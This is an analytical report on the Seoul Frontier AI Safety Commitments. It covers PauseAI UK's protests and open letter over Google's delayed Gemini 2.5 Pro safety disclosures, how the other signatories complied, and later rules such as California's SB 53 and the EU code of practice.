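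The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*, describes this as an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds, which is generous because the ministers expressed only an ambition to develop proposals. Shared thresholds would still have brought the Commitments closer to a treaty, because companies could no longer have relied entirely on thresholds they set themselves. But the ministers did not say what should happen when a model crossed one. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, while countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe". She did not mention the companies' promise not to develop such models.

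China took part in the ministers' discussions but did not sign their statement. Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese signatory to a safety agreement at Seoul.

### How people received the Commitments

The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, quotes many supporters. The government chose whom to quote, so the praise is not a fair sample of opinion, but some supporters wanted more than the Commitments. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks until companies can make them safe, but added that the Commitments would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought the Commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

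Critics mostly objected that the promises were voluntary. Geoffrey Cain, policy director of the Tech Integrity Project, told The Washington Times (2024) that company pledges would not solve such an enormous problem. According to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, objected to companies deciding what is dangerous and then choosing what to do about it. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, noticed no mention of consequences.

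The protesters had some reason to doubt voluntary promises. At Bletchley Park, four major developers had agreed to give AISI access to their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

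Stein-Perlman was more favourable than most critics. He thought the Commitments were more real than almost any other kind of promise the companies could have made, short of all adopting one specific policy. But he worried that hardly anyone read the existing frameworks closely or checked whether companies followed them, so a company might publish a meaningless one unnoticed.

Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the Commitments to help the public judge whether each company was doing enough. They have only partly done so. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve published frameworks and found that vague wording makes it hard to tell whether companies have kept their promises. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54% in the assessment, three times the median.

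California's Senate Bill 53 has since addressed part of the criticism by requiring large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind. The law still lets developers choose the thresholds, which was Bennett's complaint.

There is no known public reaction to the Commitments from PauseAI in May 2024, but it probably considered them inadequate, since it was demanding a binding treaty. In Paragraph IV, each company promised only to stop its own model and did not say whether the whole industry should stop, so the paragraph doesn't amount to support for a pause even in principle.

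### Whether the protest influenced the Commitments

The protest probably had no direct influence on the Commitments. Eight days was very little time to change a text that 16 companies in six countries had to accept, and the text's main ideas were much older.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. The same month, the British technology secretary asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, which they did on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a government paper released alongside the policies, recommended that companies specify risk thresholds in advance and commit to particular safeguards at each. Paragraphs II to IV of the Commitments follow this approach closely.

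OpenAI adopted its own framework later in 2023. Google DeepMind published one on 17 May 2024, four days after the protest, but a technical policy like that almost certainly took longer than four days to write. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counts these three companies as having detailed policies before Seoul. The promise to stop also predated Seoul. Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic had committed to pausing if its safeguards were not ready, and OpenAI to pausing as a last resort.

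The governments' texts were also well advanced. On 20 May, the day before the summit opened, Bello (2024) of the Future of Life Institute described the declaration leaders were expected to sign and the statement ministers were set to adopt.

Better evidence could change this conclusion. If a draft of the Commitments from before 13 May lacked the promise to stop, that would suggest the protest had some influence, especially if officials or company negotiators had also discussed the protest in emails. A negotiator might also say that the protest had mattered. If a minister decided after 13 May to go to Seoul because of the protests, that would be evidence of influence on the summit, though not necessarily on the Commitments. No such evidence has come to light.

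Before Seoul, PauseAI hinted that it had influenced an earlier summit. It wrote that its primary goal had been to convince a government to hold a summit, and that Britain announced one "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest". This timing is also weak evidence of influence, because many people were calling for action on AI in the spring of 2023. Public alarm that year may have made ministers keener to get promises from companies. PauseAI contributed to that alarm, but so did the Future of Life Institute's open letter and the warnings from Hinton and Bengio, and PauseAI's share would be very hard to separate from theirs.

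## How PauseAI UK held Google DeepMind to the Seoul promises

A little over a year after the DSIT protest, PauseAI UK was campaigning for Google to keep a voluntary promise. The group still wanted a treaty. *The Google DeepMind Protest*, PauseAI's account of its protest on 30 June 2025, calls a moratorium the "ultimate goal" but says the group wanted "basic accountability" first. The group feared that if companies could ignore their promises while the risks were fairly low, nobody could hold them to anything once AI threatened human survival.

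PauseAI had also hoped that the summits would lead to a treaty, and promises that nobody kept would be a poor start. *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI's briefing for the campaign, argued that holding Google to account would preserve the summits' legitimacy and help later regulation to pass. The campaign was likely to help PauseAI's case either way. If Google complied, the norm would be stronger, and if it refused, PauseAI would have a good example of why promises aren't enough. Joseph Miller drew the second conclusion that August, when he told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working".

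### Gemini 2.5 Pro's first month

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. It called the release "experimental", but within days offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. It published nothing about safety tests, which it normally reports in a model card, a document on how it built and tested a model.

On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune magazine that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told the news site TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because the release was experimental, and that it would publish one at the production launch. Fortune had also asked whether AISI or its American counterpart had tested the model, and *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported on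 9 April that Google had not answered.

Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model, and the card did not mention outside testers. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". He suspected that Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests, but said it might be holding back the results until the full launch. A Google spokesperson called any suggestion of broken commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller report with the final version (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

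On 28 April Google added 17 pages of test results. It had found "significant" improvements in areas such as hacking, though not yet dangerous ones. This time it mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google published further reports up to June without naming the testers or saying whether any government had taken part.

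### The protest and the open letter

Foot wrote in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* that PauseAI expected more than 100 people near Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June, but Transformer later put the turnout at a few dozen. The protesters staged a mock trial outside the office.

The group's written demands were narrow, but the protesters quoted in Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* talked mostly about broader concerns. Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia, said AI would kill everyone unless it was regulated soon. He wanted AI companies to face the same sort of rules as meat packers and hairdressers. Ella Hughes, who organised the protest, talked about German law graduates struggling to find work. Google DeepMind gave the local paper the same statement before and after the protest. The company said it was committed to developing AI safely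 and continued to "evolve" its testing and reporting, but did not say whether a government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On 29 August, PauseAI UK published an open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). It has 63 signatories by the group's own count, from more than ten parties. Volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask for signatures, but only 14 of the signatories were MPs. The rest sat in the House of Lords, like the former defence secretary Des Browne, or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

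The signatories asked Google to do three things:

- treat any publicly accessible model as deployed;
- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all its future models;
- state, for each model, which government agencies and outside testers took part, and when.

PauseAI had made the same demands at the protest. None of them involves a pause, so politicians could sign without supporting one. As a result, PauseAI UK probably got some signatures it could not have got for a treaty.

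Google DeepMind told TIME that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models went through checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the other testers. But it said it had given AISI the model only after the release on 25 March. Fortune had tried to find out about AISI's role almost five months earlier. Getting an answer was the campaign's clearest result, although TIME deserves some of the credit for asking.

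### Whether Google broke the Commitments

PauseAI accused Google of "explicitly" violating paragraph VIII of the Commitments, but of violating only the "spirit" of paragraph I.

Paragraph I requires a company to assess a model's risks "before deploying" it. Google said that it had done this, and nobody has shown otherwise. Bankston's suspicion was inferred from a model card with little detail. The company should also consider, "as appropriate", the results of tests by independent evaluators, its home government or other bodies that its government favours. Google's home government is that of the United States, so even without the words "as appropriate" it would be hard to read paragraph I as a duty to go to AISI first.

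The most troubling fact in the affair is that the British government's testers received the model after the public did, when any danger they found would already have reached millions of people. This did not breach the wording of the promises, so PauseAI was right to claim only a breach of their spirit.

The two sides may also have meant different things by "deploying". Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists outside access to a preview version labelled 05-06 as part of Google's testing before deployment. If that label is a date, the testers had a version from six weeks after the first release. Google may have counted only the final version as deployed, the definition the letter's signatories objected to.

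Paragraph VII promises "public transparency" about how the company is carrying out the other promises, but it sets no deadline. A commentator on AI safety raised a similar point against the letter, noting that Google had promised to report its models' capabilities but not to do so on the day of release. He thought that a deadline on release day would lead companies to rush their tests, and would have preferred to allow a month. Others replied that most people would take such a promise to mean a report at release, since a later one is of little use to people already using the model. Their reading is more natural, but a delay of 22 days doesn't clearly break a promise with no date in it. (Google did not use the paragraph's exception for commercial secrets in its statements to TIME and Fortune.)

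Under paragraph VIII, a company must explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess its models, so a company that uses none must say so. Google gave no answer for a month, then said only that some outsiders had taken part, without naming them. It did not say until August whether they included a government.

PauseAI's case is much stronger here, though "explicitly" slightly overstates it. Paragraph VIII has no deadline either, and it doesn't clearly require a separate explanation for each model. Still, when a defender of the letter pointed the same commentator to PauseAI's briefing, he agreed that on balance Google had not fully complied. He added that maybe he just didn't care much about these particular promises.

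That reaction is understandable, because Google could have met PauseAI's complaint under paragraph VIII with one sentence on 25 March saying that no government had tested the model yet. This disclosure alone would not have made anyone safer, but AISI's supporters would have known what to complain about.

### Why PauseAI UK chose Google

The commentator also objected that other companies were doing far worse. He ranked Google no lower than third for publishing test results, well ahead of Meta and xAI. When the letter came out, for example, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first model card.

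*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) adds that OpenAI refused to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The Commitments cover only frontier AI, so a company can avoid them by deciding that its new model doesn't qualify.

Miller told TIME that PauseAI UK was also concerned about the other cases, but had focused on Google because Google DeepMind had its headquarters nearby in London. The letter's defenders added that Meta and xAI already had a bad reputation for safety, while few people had heard about Google's lapse. These are sensible reasons for a British group to start with Google, and a company with a good reputation has more to lose. But the signatories also wrote that Google "would be among the first to abandon" the standards, and they mentioned no other company. Anyone who read only the letter would have got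 the wrong idea of how Google compared with its rivals.

### Early access to Gemini 3 Pro

Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. In the launch post, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, the company said it had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI" and named the same three outside testers as in August. It referred readers to a model card at launch, although it was releasing the model "in preview", as it had with Gemini 2.5 Pro that April.

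Google DeepMind followed with a longer safety report the same month, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Outside testers for chemical and biological risks found that the model might save trained people time but gave less trained people little help. They had tested a similar, earlier version of the model, and Google did not name them in that passage. These disclosures meet part of the letter's third demand, but Google does not appear to have published the timeline that the signatories wanted.

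PauseAI UK has since noted that the early access came a couple of months after its letter, but it has not said outright that the letter caused it. Only the timing connects the two, and Google did not mention the letter in its launch post. In December, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind had worked with AISI to test its most capable models since November 2023. If so, early access may have been normal practice and Gemini 2.5 Pro the exception. Google had also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025, which gave it a separate reason to arrange outside tests. The letter may have added some pressure, since Google could expect journalists to ask the same question again.

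In January 2026 a minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered a parliamentary question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access. He said the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The public therefore has to rely on the companies to disclose this access, which makes paragraph VIII more important than it first looks.

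The letter did more for PauseAI UK's standing in Parliament. According to the group, several MPs who signed it later spoke in a December 2025 debate on AI safety that the group helped organise. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, has also proposed PauseAI UK's suggested amendment to a cyber security bill.

### How the other signatories have done

Google at least had a safety framework. METR's December 2025 count, which seems to be the latest, found published frameworks from only 12 of the 20 signatories, ten months after the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies with none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as failing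 to keep the promise. These failures are clearer than Google's because the Commitments did set a date for publishing frameworks.

In paragraph IV, all 20 companies promised "not to develop or deploy" a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve published frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies' frameworks include both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The other 14 companies had not written the whole promise into a framework of their own.

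*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an independent assessment by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, gave companies' frameworks low marks. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The low scores are not very surprising, because the researchers were comparing a young industry with aviation and nuclear power. They also graded what companies had written rather than what they did. It is still worrying that no company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and that most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

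Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers the companies' wider conduct. Anthropic again came first. DeepSeek, which had not signed the Commitments, failed, but so did xAI and Mistral, which had. The institute called for a pause in 2023 and is not a neutral judge, but SaferAI also ranked Anthropic first.

At least one signatory, OpenAI, has loosened its terms for holding back a dangerous model. It revised its framework in April 2025, in the same week as Google's late model card. Kahn and Nolan reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Paragraph IV contains no exception for what competitors do. OpenAI did publish the change, as the Commitments require, and some experts praised its openness, but the exception would apply when a promise to stop is hardest to keep. SaferAI's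 researchers found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could lead them to lower their standards together.

Anthropic may also no longer belong among the six, because METR's count is based on version 2.2 of the company's policy, which version 3.0 replaced in February 2026.

### What has become law

Two sets of rules now make parts of the Commitments binding on some companies. One is California's SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although SaferAI's researchers note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The law also covers companies' internal use of models, which the Commitments leave out. Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved by the time they deploy a new frontier model. This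 requirement would have addressed most of PauseAI's complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The EU's code of practice goes further on outside testing than the Seoul promises, which qualify it with "as appropriate" and "if at all". Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those that do must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. They must also have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is as safe as one that has already passed or the company has tried and failed to find an evaluator. They must give the evaluators enough time and access, including to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards.

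Like SB 53, the code lets the company choose its threshold. It only requires that the company's risk levels be measurable and that at least one be higher than the model has reached. SB 53 might even discourage clear promises to stop, because a company can be fined for breaking a promise in its framework, and a vague promise is safer. But a $1 million fine is small for a company of Google's size.

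Britain has no comparable law. During the 2024 election campaign Peter Kyle, who then became technology secretary, said he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, a month before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, the government had reportedly delayed its AI regulation plans to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach.
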